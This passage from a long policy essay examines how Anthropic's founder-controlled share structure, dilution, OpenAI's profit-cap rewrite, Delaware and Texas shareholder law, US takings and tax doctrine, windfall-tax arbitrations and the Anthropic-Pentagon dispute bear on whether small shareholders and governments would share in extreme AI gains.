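New share issues cannot dilute the class F share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the co-founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the class A votes. The class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which could take decades. Until then, Anthropic warns, the votes of class A holders will usually not affect the result.

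The founders also own about 240 million class A shares each, which give them roughly an eighth of the company's profits and, together with class F, about 60% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their share of the profits to about 2.5% but still leave them with a majority of the general vote. The pledge suggests that they are not mainly after money, but once it was carried out, they would also lose very little if the shares did badly.

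The founders' majority elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four through its class T share. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have no role in daily management. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

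The trust probably protects small shareholders against founders who want to enrich themselves, because its directors have no obvious reason to help them. It offers less protection against decisions that sacrifice profit for the company's mission, since the trust exists partly to allow such decisions. Outsiders have also had trouble checking the trust's powers. When loops (2026) examined the company's charter that October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement was still private, as was a voting agreement that might affect how the trust chooses directors.

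Anthropic's suppliers have a different conflict of interest. If Google charged Anthropic $1 billion more for computing, it would gain $1 billion as a supplier and lose only about $134 million through its 13.4% stake. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of shares alongside the IPO. Neither company can vote its shares on general matters, so a bad contract would still need the agreement of Anthropic's managers. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured the company.

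### What dilution costs

Anthropic's final prospectus gives 13.22 billion shares outstanding, not counting the extra shares that the underwriters later bought. Options, promised employee shares and other commitments bring the total to about 18.14 billion, according to Bercea. Someone who owns 1% of the outstanding shares has 132.2 million of them. If Anthropic issues everything it has promised, her stake falls to

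132.2 million / 18.14 billion ≈ 0.73%

and she receives 27% less of any given profit. She would need 181.4 million shares to own a full 1%.

A smaller percentage is not always a loss, because new shareholders may bring money with them. If a company worth *V* has *N* shares and sells *n* new ones at a price *p*, each share is then worth

(*V* + *pn*) / (*N* + *n*)

In the earlier example, issuing 250 million free shares cut the share price from $100 to $80. If the founders paid $40 for each share, the price would fall to $88, and if they paid $100, it would not fall at all. Giving shares to employees may also offset the fall in the share price if it helps the company keep good researchers.

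Buyers could read about Anthropic's existing commitments before the IPO, so the price should already reflect them. A large, unexpected grant is the greater danger. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote on new employee share plans, and on private sales of 20% or more of a company's stock below the market price, but Anthropic's founders can win an ordinary shareholder vote by themselves.

### How OpenAI rewrote its profit cap

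OpenAI once had an explicit rule about who would receive extreme gains. When it began taking investors' money in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Later investors had lower limits. Everything above the limits would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose mission is to benefit humanity.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it replaced these capped claims with ordinary shares. The non-profit received 26% of the business and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

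Whether this was a good exchange for the non-profit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that all the investors together could have received under the old limits. If the company is worth *V*, which is more than *C*, the non-profit would have received *V* − *C* under the old rule. It now gets 0.26*V*, ignoring its right to more shares. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if *V* is below about 1.35*C*, and worse above that. If *C* were $1 trillion and OpenAI came to be worth $10 trillion, the kind of extreme outcome the cap was designed for, the non-profit would have $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

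The change was legal. OpenAI's board and investors agreed to it, but humanity had no vote. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and did not object. New investors also had a lot of leverage, since SoftBank could have reduced its planned investment if OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of 2025. A promise about extreme gains is therefore only as secure as the rules for changing it. Investors benefited in this case, but small shareholders could lose in a future renegotiation if the founders and the largest investors can approve it without them.

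### What shareholders can win in court

Founder control is common among AI companies. Alphabet's founders have a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. SpaceX's founder also has shares with extra votes (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

Small shareholders have sometimes limited this control by suing. In 2012, Google planned to issue non-voting shares so that its founders could keep their voting majority as the company issued more stock. Shareholders sued, and under the settlement Google later paid holders of the new shares about $522 million because those shares traded at a discount. In 2016, Facebook proposed non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and stay in control. It dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was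 due to testify in a shareholder suit over it.

Both companies were incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic is. Delaware law requires directors to act carefully and loyally, and forbids controlling shareholders from using their power to enrich themselves unfairly at the other owners' expense. Courts usually leave business decisions to the board. But when a controller is on both sides of a deal, courts may apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, which generally requires the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair.

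Even a very small shareholder can sue the people who control a company, often with lawyers who are paid only if they win. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion. A judge cancelled the package in 2024, but Delaware's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

Amendments to Delaware's corporate law had already made such cases harder in March 2025. Previously, a controller could avoid the entire fairness test only with approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. Now either one is enough, except when the controller is buying out the other shareholders, which still requires both. The amendments also generally don't treat anyone with less than a third of the votes as a controller, and they limit most requests for internal records to formal documents such as board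 minutes. Supporters wanted to make the law more predictable and keep companies from leaving the state. As a result of the changes, a committee of Anthropic's directors could approve a deal with the founders, and a small shareholder might never get to vote on it.

A small shareholder could have less protection in Texas, where Tesla moved its incorporation in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla chose 3%, then worth more than $30 billion. SpaceX is also a Texas company, and 3% of it at its IPO valuation would be about $52 billion.

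Delaware also offers appraisal, which lets shareholders who reject a cash buyout ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares. In listed companies, the shareholders seeking appraisal usually need to hold, between them, more than 1% of the class or shares worth more than $1 million. Courts often treat the agreed price as the best evidence of value. When Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought out Dell's shareholders at $13.75 a share in 2013, a judge put the fair value at $17.62, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision, saying the deal price deserved heavy weight. Relying on the deal price works badly if the buyer knows about a breakthrough that the market has not heard of.

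None of these remedies reliably produces dividends. Courts very rarely order a company to pay them. Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's plans under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends".

### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public purpose written in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. It could therefore delay a profitable model because of safety concerns, and shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. Directors of an ordinary company have much of this freedom too, but they must be able to connect the decision to the company's long-run value, while directors of a public benefit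 corporation can admit that it will cost shareholders money.

This status does not excuse self-dealing, so directors who pay too much for a founder's business still face the usual duty of loyalty. But the status gives directors a plausible explanation for many decisions that leave shareholders with less, including never paying a dividend.

The public benefit is also hard to enforce. Members of the public cannot sue if directors neglect it. Shareholders in a listed company can, but only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. For Anthropic, $2 million was about 24,000 shares at the IPO price. By default, a Delaware company can give up its public benefit status if its board and a majority of its voting shares agree. At Anthropic this would probably be harder, because the trust elects most of the board and the charter makes changes to the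 company's structure difficult.

Axios suggested before the IPO that the balancing duty might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. The shares still sold above the planned price range, so most buyers do not seem to have worried much about it. But there is little history to judge by. The next largest listed public benefit corporation is Veeva, which makes software for drug companies.

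### Does founder control make AI safer?

Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can refuse to release a dangerous model even if refusing costs investors billions, but the same votes would protect them if they wanted to release a model too early. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it concentrates authority over AI safety and acceptable uses in a small group. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, describes the choice of Anthropic's trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

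Voting rights may also matter less in a crisis than they seem to. In November 2023, the OpenAI non-profit's board used its full legal power to dismiss Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

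On paper, OpenAI's foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that under the company's safety framework, Altman normally makes the final decision on a release. Small shareholders have little influence under either company's arrangement.

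The financial evidence is more favourable to founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, for American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. But the figures suggest that insiders' self-dealing has not usually hurt investors in such companies badly, at least in the first three years. Transformative AI might offer insiders far larger sums than most of these companies did.

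### Pooled votes and stronger charters

One proposal is for small shareholders to vote together, either through a fund or by giving their votes to a common representative. This would achieve little in Anthropic's general votes. If individuals received 15% of its IPO, they bought about 169 million shares, which together carry about 1% of the general vote. Class F would outvote all the class A shares combined.

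Pooling is more useful for legal rights. A group with those 169 million shares would easily pass the $2 million threshold for a public benefit lawsuit, and could afford lawyers and analysts to watch for bad deals. Its votes could also matter when the law or the charter requires approval from shareholders other than the founders, or when the founders are deadlocked. But savers who invest through an index fund would need the fund to pass its votes on to them, as some large fund managers now do for some funds.

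Stronger charter terms could protect small shareholders more directly. A charter could require both unaffiliated shareholders and an independent committee to approve any large deal with founders or major suppliers. It could also require those shareholders to approve large share grants, and require the company to pay out part of its profits once they pass a very high level. A right to buy new shares in proportion to existing holdings, a common safeguard, would help less, since people without spare money could not use it.

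These terms would restrict only how the founders divide the money and leave them free to decide when a model is safe to release, so protecting a safety mission is not a good reason to reject them. It is harder to decide whether the founders' extra votes should expire automatically. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of an IPO, but that could remove the founders' protection from pressure for profit just as AI becomes most dangerous.

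A charter term also needs protection against later changes. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on amendments that harm its special rights, but the founders own nearly a fifth of Anthropic's class A. Allowing only unaffiliated shareholders to give up these protections would be stronger and would avoid the weakness in OpenAI's cap.

Investors have the most leverage before they buy shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and private sale, according to Zinner, so it has little immediate reason to offer new terms. That could change, because $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. OpenAI has not listed yet, so large pension funds could still make such terms a condition of buying its shares.

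## Can a government bind itself not to take the gains?

Stronger charter terms would bind a company's founders, but a government that wants the company's profits can change the law. Bostrom therefore asks governments to promise to respect AI companies' property. Governments would make this promise while they still wanted investors' money, but would have to keep it after the companies had become enormously valuable.

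### Why the promise gets harder to keep

The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and economists now call it the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can insist on low taxes before it invests, because it could build its mine in another country. Once it has spent a billion dollars on the mine, it can't leave without losing the money. If the mine then turns out to be very profitable, the government has more reason to demand a larger share and less reason to fear a refusal. If investors expect this, they stay away or ask for better terms at the start, so a government that can't bind itself may lose too.

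Let *V* be the value of what the government could take, *φ* the fraction that courts would make it pay back, and *K* its other costs, such as lost votes and investors who leave the country. Taking the company pays if

(1 − *φ*) × *V* > *K*

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, courts would award its owners half of that if the government seized it, and the other costs of seizure come to $2 trillion. The government would gain $0.5 trillion at a cost of $2 trillion, so it keeps its promise. If the company's value rises a hundredfold and the other costs stay the same, the government would gain $50 trillion. Courts would then have to award the owners at least 98% of the company's value to make seizure unprofitable.

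The other costs would probably rise too, though perhaps much less than the value. AI companies have one advantage over mines in that their products age quickly. A government that seized an AI company would soon need its researchers and investors for the next model, and many of them might leave. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over the research. Compensation grows with the company's value, so the strength of the protection depends heavily on when the law requires compensation.

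### When the US has to pay compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution permits nationalisation, but the government must pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. In 1984, the Supreme Court unanimously let Hawaii make large landowners sell to their tenants to reduce the concentration of land ownership. On Oahu, the state's most populous island, 22 owners had held nearly three quarters of the freehold titles. Congress could give a similar reason for taking AI shares if a few people came to own most of the economy, but it would have to pay for them. The president would need authority from Congress to seize the shares. President Truman lacked such authority when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Court ruled against him in 1952.

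The Constitution requires just compensation, which normally means the market price on the day of the taking. This protects the price of shares better than their use as insurance. In the earlier example, a company is worth $10 billion today and has a 10% chance of rising to $91 billion. If the government takes it now, someone with $1,000 of shares gets $1,000. She loses nothing on average, but she would miss out on the $9,100 her shares would have been worth in a boom, when she might also have lost her wages.

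This rule also gives a government a financial reason to act early. Buying all of Anthropic's outstanding shares at the IPO price would cost about $1.1 trillion. After a hundredfold rise in the share price, it would cost $110 trillion, roughly 20 times what the federal government collects in a year. A government that waited that long could not afford to nationalise the company lawfully and would need a cheaper method.

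Regulation is one such method. Courts usually decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking with a test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The test weighs the owner's economic loss, how much the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The Court ruled against the owners, citing earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value and received nothing.

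A safety rule that kept an AI company from releasing its best model could therefore cost shareholders most of their money without giving them a claim. Bostrom accepts this because he wants the government to keep the power to block unsafe products. But shareholders would find it hard to prove that a government was using safety as a pretext. They might have a stronger case if a rule forced a company to reveal its trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property. A Lawfare article predicts that AI companies will be especially likely to bring such claims, but notes that few businesses have done so and that scholars disagree on whether the Takings Clause covers patents.

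### How much the government can tax

Governments can avoid paying compensation even more easily through taxes, because American courts almost never treat an ordinary tax as a taking. In 1934, the Supreme Court upheld a state tax on margarine that a seller said would destroy his business. During the Second World War, Congress taxed companies' excess profits at rates of up to 95%, though it capped the total tax bill. In 1980, it imposed a windfall tax of up to 70% on part of the price of oil, and the Court later upheld it. Congress can also tax some gains retroactively. In 1994, the Court allowed it to close an expensive tax loophole and backdate the change by more than a year.

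If Congress raised the tax on AI profits from 21% to 95%, shareholders would keep 5 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79. If investors expected the increase to last, the shares would lose about 94% of their value, even though the government had not taken any of them. The Supreme Court has said that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but since the 1930s it has hardly ever struck down a federal tax for that reason.

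Congress has much less freedom when it takes property other than money. A New Deal programme to support raisin prices made farmers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine justices agreed that this was a taking, though the government could have raised prices by limiting how many raisins farmers sold. Whether a measure counts as a taking can therefore depend more on its form than on how much it costs the owner.

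### Would Sanders's stock tax survive in court?

Sanders's bill, which would make each large AI company issue new shares until the government owned half of it, looks more like the raisin programme than an income tax. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that this would be a taking, whatever Sanders calls it. He points out that the government can owe compensation for a much smaller intrusion, as in *Loretto* (1982), where the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a small cable television box on her roof. Somin adds that one of Sanders's main aims is to control the companies, whereas a tax normally takes only money. According to the U.S. Senate text, a company would have to issue the shares even if its charter forbade it or required shareholders'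 approval.

The bill's defenders can reply that existing owners would keep all their shares, though each share would be worth less, as happens with any tax on a company. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors behind the idea, also cite a precedent in their LPE Project essay. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think company shares fit that description.

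This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Court's majority in *Horne* explained that wild oysters had belonged to Maryland, which could set conditions for taking them, while raisins belonged to the farmers who grew them. The bill's finding that AI is "a public resource" may therefore be legally useful, since AI shares would be a bit more like oysters if judges accepted it. But the public did not own the books and images in the training data the way Maryland owned its oysters, and many of them have private copyright holders.

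Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting a tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay it in shares. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $500 billion, and most companies could raise that much only by issuing stock. But the tax might still count as a "direct" tax, which is the bill's other constitutional problem.

The Constitution requires excises, such as taxes on particular activities or goods, to follow the same rules nationwide. Direct taxes other than income taxes must instead raise money from each state in proportion to its population. As *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* explains, almost no tax can meet both requirements. If a $7 trillion tax on AI companies had to be divided by population, West Virginia, with about 0.5% of the American population, would have to provide about $35 billion despite having no large AI developer to tax.

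Sanders labels his tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and there is some historical precedent for this. For much of the period between 1916 and 1945, the US taxed companies on the value of their capital stock, and the Supreme Court treated this as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But the rate was around 0.1%. A court could reasonably ask whether a tax of half the company is still a charge for doing business or a tax on owning the company.

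Scholars disagree about how strictly judges should draw this line. *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* (Brooks and Gamage 2021) argues that careful drafting should minimize a wealth tax's constitutional risk. Glogower (2024) considers apportionment the modern Court's most important limit on Congress's power to tax. He thinks this limit rests on a misreading of the Constitution and protects the rich. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of some foreign companies. It left open whether Congress can tax gains in value that owners have not yet received, though four of the nine justices suggested that it cannot.

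The bill would probably fail in court as it stands, mainly because of *Horne*. A tax paid in cash would be more likely to survive, and a very high tax on profits would almost certainly be lawful. The Constitution therefore protects shareholders well against a compulsory transfer of stock, but gives them little protection against losing the same amount through income tax.

If courts upheld the stock tax, nothing would stop Congress from passing another "one-time" tax later. A second tax of the same kind would cut the original owners' stake from half of the company to a quarter. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) warns that a tax collecting more shares every year could dilute private owners completely. He prefers giving the government a golden share, which would leave the profits with shareholders.

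A government could also press companies to donate shares. Somin considers this less clearly unconstitutional than the bill. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that such deals are voluntary. Shareholders would have trouble challenging a donation, since their directors would have agreed to it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that this administration or the next could undo a contractual stake without asking the public. They argue that a tax passed by Congress would be more predictable for the companies as well.

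### Can Congress make a promise it can't take back?

Congress could pass a law promising never to nationalise AI companies or single them out for high taxes, but a later Congress could repeal it without owing anyone compensation. The Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to states. A president's pledge is weaker still, because officials can bind the government only where the law authorises them to.

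A contract gives stronger protection. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Congress changed the rules in 1989, leaving many of the banks with too little capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay damages because, although Congress was free to change the law, the government had promised to bear the cost if it did.

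A contract could also protect a company against tax changes. When the government sold some other failing savings banks, the buyers expected to deduct certain losses from their taxes, but in 1993 Congress cancelled the deduction with a law aimed at those buyers. A federal appeals court ruled in *Centex* (2005) that this broke the government's contract with them. An AI company could therefore ask the government to promise compensation for any special tax. The promise would need very clear wording, because courts are reluctant to conclude that the government has agreed to pay for changes in the law.

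However, damages can be slow and small. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in *Winstar*, won $909 million from a trial court in 1999. The appeals court threw out the larger part as too speculative, and the case ended in 2004 with an award of $381 million, 15 years after Congress changed the rules. Lost AI profits might be even harder to prove. A contract could avoid some of these problems by specifying in advance how to calculate the payment.

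An older case suggests what might happen if the payment were enormous. Government bonds from the First World War promised repayment in gold dollars of a fixed weight. Congress cancelled such promises in 1933 and devalued the dollar the next year. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 bond, demanded $16,931. In 1935, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no right to break the promise, but that Perry had not shown any loss, so he got no damages. The amounts at stake across the economy were huge, and President Roosevelt had prepared a speech saying he would not obey an unfavourable ruling. Judges who had to decide whether the government owed AI shareholders $50 trillion would face similar pressure.

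### How Fannie Mae's shareholders lost their income

Shareholders can also lose the profits while keeping their shares. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American home loans, nearly collapsed in 2008, and a federal agency took control of them as conservator. The Treasury promised to keep them solvent in return for preferred shares that paid a 10% dividend, plus the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. People kept trading the old shares.

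In 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the agency and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a "net worth sweep", which required the companies to pay the Treasury all their net worth above a small reserve every quarter. Suppose the Treasury had put $100 billion into a company that earned $30 billion in a year. The company would have paid $10 billion and kept $20 billion under the old terms, but would have paid all $30 billion under the sweep. Over about four years, the companies paid at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old terms.

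Shareholders sued and mostly lost. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had stayed within its powers, because the law let it act in the public's interest as well as the companies'. A federal appeals court rejected the takings claims in 2022, partly because shareholders in such heavily regulated companies should have known that the government might take control. But in 2023, a jury awarded shareholders $612 million, finding that the sweep violated their contractual rights. The award was based on the fall in the share price on the day the sweep was announced, and was about 0.5% of the extra $124 billion.

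The comparison with AI has limits, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have failed without public money. But it could fit OGI-1, in which one company receives subsidies and protection from competitors. It might also fit a company like Anthropic if it needed a government rescue to meet its spending commitments. Rescue terms that look reasonable while a company is nearly worthless can give the government everything when it recovers. Guaranteeing only that shareholders will keep their shares would not prevent this.

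### What happened when other countries taxed windfalls

Foreign investors also have the protection of investment treaties, in which two governments promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and usually to treat them fairly. Many treaties let an investor take the government to arbitration, where a panel, usually of three people, decides the case outside the country's own courts. Large investors may also negotiate a stabilisation clause, a contract term in which the government agrees either not to raise their taxes or to compensate them if it does.

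In 2006, when oil prices were soaring, Ecuador passed a windfall tax that took half of any amount oil companies received per barrel above the price when they signed their contracts. The next year, it raised the rate to 99%. If the price was $25 a barrel when a company signed and later rose to $75, the company kept $50 a barrel at the 50% rate and $25.50 at the 99% rate.

The arbitration panels in the Murphy and Perenco cases accepted Ecuador's 50% tax rate but ruled that the 99% rate was unfair treatment. The panel in the Burlington case decided that even the 99% rate was not expropriation, because the company could still make money. Burlington won about $380 million only because Ecuador later took over its oil fields. A guarantee that covers only expropriation therefore has a serious gap, because a tax can take nearly all of an extreme gain without counting as expropriation.

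Mongolia's case shows why stabilisation clauses matter. In 2006, it imposed a 68% windfall tax on gold revenue above $500 an ounce. Sergei Paushok, a Russian investor, challenged the tax in arbitration and lost that claim in 2011. The panel noted that he had not obtained a stability agreement. The mining companies behind Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit, were in a stronger position because they had not yet built the mine. In 2009, they got an agreement that fixed their main taxes for decades, and Mongolia decided to repeal the windfall tax. The agreement gave the companies bargaining power, but Mongolia still demanded better terms once the mine existed, and in 2022 the mine's owners forgave about $2.4 billion of the government's debt.

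Investors who win an arbitration case may also still not be paid. Russia destroyed the oil company Yukos in the 2000s with enormous tax bills and a forced sale of its main business. In 2014, a panel in The Hague awarded its majority shareholders $50 billion after finding that Russia had used the tax system to bankrupt the company. Russia refused to pay and fought the award in Dutch courts until it lost its last appeal there in October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion, and the shareholders were still looking for Russian assets abroad to seize.

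### Which foreign shareholders have a treaty

Foreigners can generally claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment too, although the US can seize enemies' property without compensation in wartime. Treaties add only limited protection, because the US has no modern investment treaty with many of the countries whose citizens and funds are likely to buy AI shares.

| Shareholder's home country | Treaty with the US | Who can bring a case |
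|---|---|---|
| Singapore, South Korea | Trade agreement with an investment chapter | The shareholder, by arbitration |
| Poland, Turkey, Argentina | Investment treaty | The shareholder, by arbitration |
| Japan, Germany | Friendship treaty from the 1950s | Usually only the government |
| China, India, Brazil, Britain, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No modern investment treaty | Nobody, under a treaty |

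Singapore's state fund GIC could therefore probably start arbitration over its Anthropic shares, while a Chinese or Qatari fund could not. American shareholders can't use these treaties against their own government. Even investors covered by a treaty would have trouble challenging a tax. Under recent American treaties, the two countries' tax authorities can block a claim by agreeing that a tax is not expropriation. These treaties also let each government do what it considers necessary for its essential security, and the US would surely invoke this exception for advanced AI. In the first three decades of investor arbitration against it, the US never lost a case.

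Bostrom suggests writing support for foreign investors into new treaties. That would help people from countries in the last row of the table, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law. The foreign government could still complain that the US had broken international law, but its citizens could not enforce the treaty in American courts. Bostrom therefore prefers to rely mainly on constitutional protection of property. He is probably right to do so for physical seizure, but the Constitution is no better than a treaty at stopping high taxes.

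### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government may care more about controlling an AI company than about its profits. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because it would not remove its restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The 1950 act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. Bostrom mentions it as one way the government already controls defence contractors, and says it can also force them to disclose what their technology can do.

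The government would normally pay for what it ordered, so shareholders could keep their shares and earn a profit. But they would lose the ability to decide, through their company, what to sell and on what terms. Lawyers disagreed on whether the act could force Anthropic to provide a version of Claude that it did not offer to anyone. No court settled this, because the government did not carry out the threat. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable technology out of military systems. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the government could have just cancelled the contract and picked another supplier.

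Anthropic challenged the supply chain risk designation in two courts and received conflicting rulings. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she concluded that the Pentagon was punishing the company for publicly criticising the government during contract negotiations.

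On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect for the other designation.

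Investors were not greatly alarmed, since they valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion two months later. But the episode shows how a government can put pressure on a company without taking its shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention another case from 2026, in which executive branch orders made Anthropic take its Fable model offline. If such measures lowered profits, a guarantee against expropriation would seldom help shareholders, because they would usually have to prove that officials had broken the law, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

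### Could companies make themselves harder to seize?

Bostrom proposes several devices to make seizure harder or less rewarding. The simplest are public pledges and lobbying. A leader who has repeatedly promised to respect AI companies' property would be embarrassed to break that promise, and investors might lose trust in other promises too. This raises *K* in the inequality at the start. But the embarrassment doesn't grow in proportion to the company's value, and the next president may not feel bound by the pledge.

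Moving data centres and intellectual property abroad reduces *V*, the value the government can take. If 40% of a $100 trillion company were out of reach, seizure would bring in at most $60 trillion, which is still far more than $2 trillion. The company's headquarters, managers and most of its staff would remain in the US, where courts could order them to cooperate. A government could also copy an AI model from a computer at home, even if other copies were abroad. It would then have the technology but not the foreign computing power.

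The countries that host these assets might also seize them. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* notes that some countries, such as China, lack strong property rights. Bostrom counts on foreign governments being able to seize local assets as a last resort if the US breaks its promises. But they might seize them for their own gain, and each new location gives spies another chance to steal the models. The US might therefore refuse to let a company move its most valuable technology abroad.

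Bostrom's most unusual idea is a shared technical veto, which would let a group of foreign countries stop the company's data centres if the US seized them. No country could do this alone, and he suggests requiring, for example, two thirds of the group to agree. In principle this is a powerful deterrent, because it threatens the company's whole value and so becomes stronger as the company becomes more valuable.

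The US seems very unlikely to accept a foreign veto over its data centres. The countries holding the veto could also use it in a trade dispute or a war, and hospitals or power companies might depend on the data centres by then. A government that physically controlled the data centres might find a way to remove the veto. Foreign countries might also hesitate to stop the data centres, because doing so would hurt shareholders as much as the government. Small savers would have no vote on the decision. Shared control makes more sense as a way for governments to prevent misuse of AI than as a way to protect dividends.

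### What a credible guarantee could cover

No American law or contract can make seizure impossible, but a contract could make the government owe a large, clearly defined sum for it. Congress would need to authorise the contract and state unmistakably that the government bears the cost of specified changes in the law. The contract could cover nationalisation, compulsory share issues, forced sales by foreign owners, and rescue terms that take all future profits. Ordinary shareholders should be able to enforce it, because a company's managers might give up the claim in return for favours. Owners should be paid what the company was worth before the threat of seizure lowered its price.

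Taxes are the hardest part of the guarantee, because the government could take nearly everything through unrestricted taxes but will need new ones to support people who lose their wages. The contract should not restrict taxes that apply to everybody, such as the corporate income tax and taxes on dividends, capital gains and inheritances, even if Congress raises them. It also shouldn't restrict safety rules or antitrust law, except for measures that single out a company to take its profits.

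For a special tax on AI profits, the contract could set a ceiling instead of a ban. Suppose companies pay 21% on the first $500 billion of annual profit and never more than 50% on anything above that. A company that earned $3 trillion would pay at most

0.21 × $500 billion + 0.50 × $2,500 billion = $1,355 billion

which is 45% of its profit and about $3,960 for each American. Its owners would keep $1,645 billion. Buyers would know the worst case and could take it into account in the price they paid for the shares. The government would also have less reason to seize the company, because it would already receive almost half of the profit.

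Such a ceiling would be more believable than a promise of low taxes, although the government could still exceed it and pay damages, or refuse to pay. The contract would also need to distinguish a special tax on AI from a general wealth tax. A 2% annual tax on every fortune above $1 billion should count as a general tax even if most of those fortunes consist of AI shares, but a tax only on AI shares should count towards the ceiling, whatever Congress called it.

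## Does wide share ownership make governments less likely to seize companies?

A contract protects shareholders only if future governments honour it, and they are more likely to do so if voters want them to. Supporters of broad ownership expect people who own AI shares to vote against seizing those shares. If they are right, distributing the shares widely would also make governments less likely to seize them.

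### How shares could change votes

In *Machiavellian Privatization*, Biais and Perotti (2002) modelled a country with two parties, in which middle-income voters normally support the left because they gain from redistribution. A right-wing government that is privatising state companies can win them over by ensuring they get enough shares. The left's policies would lower the value of those shares, so these voters switch to the right.

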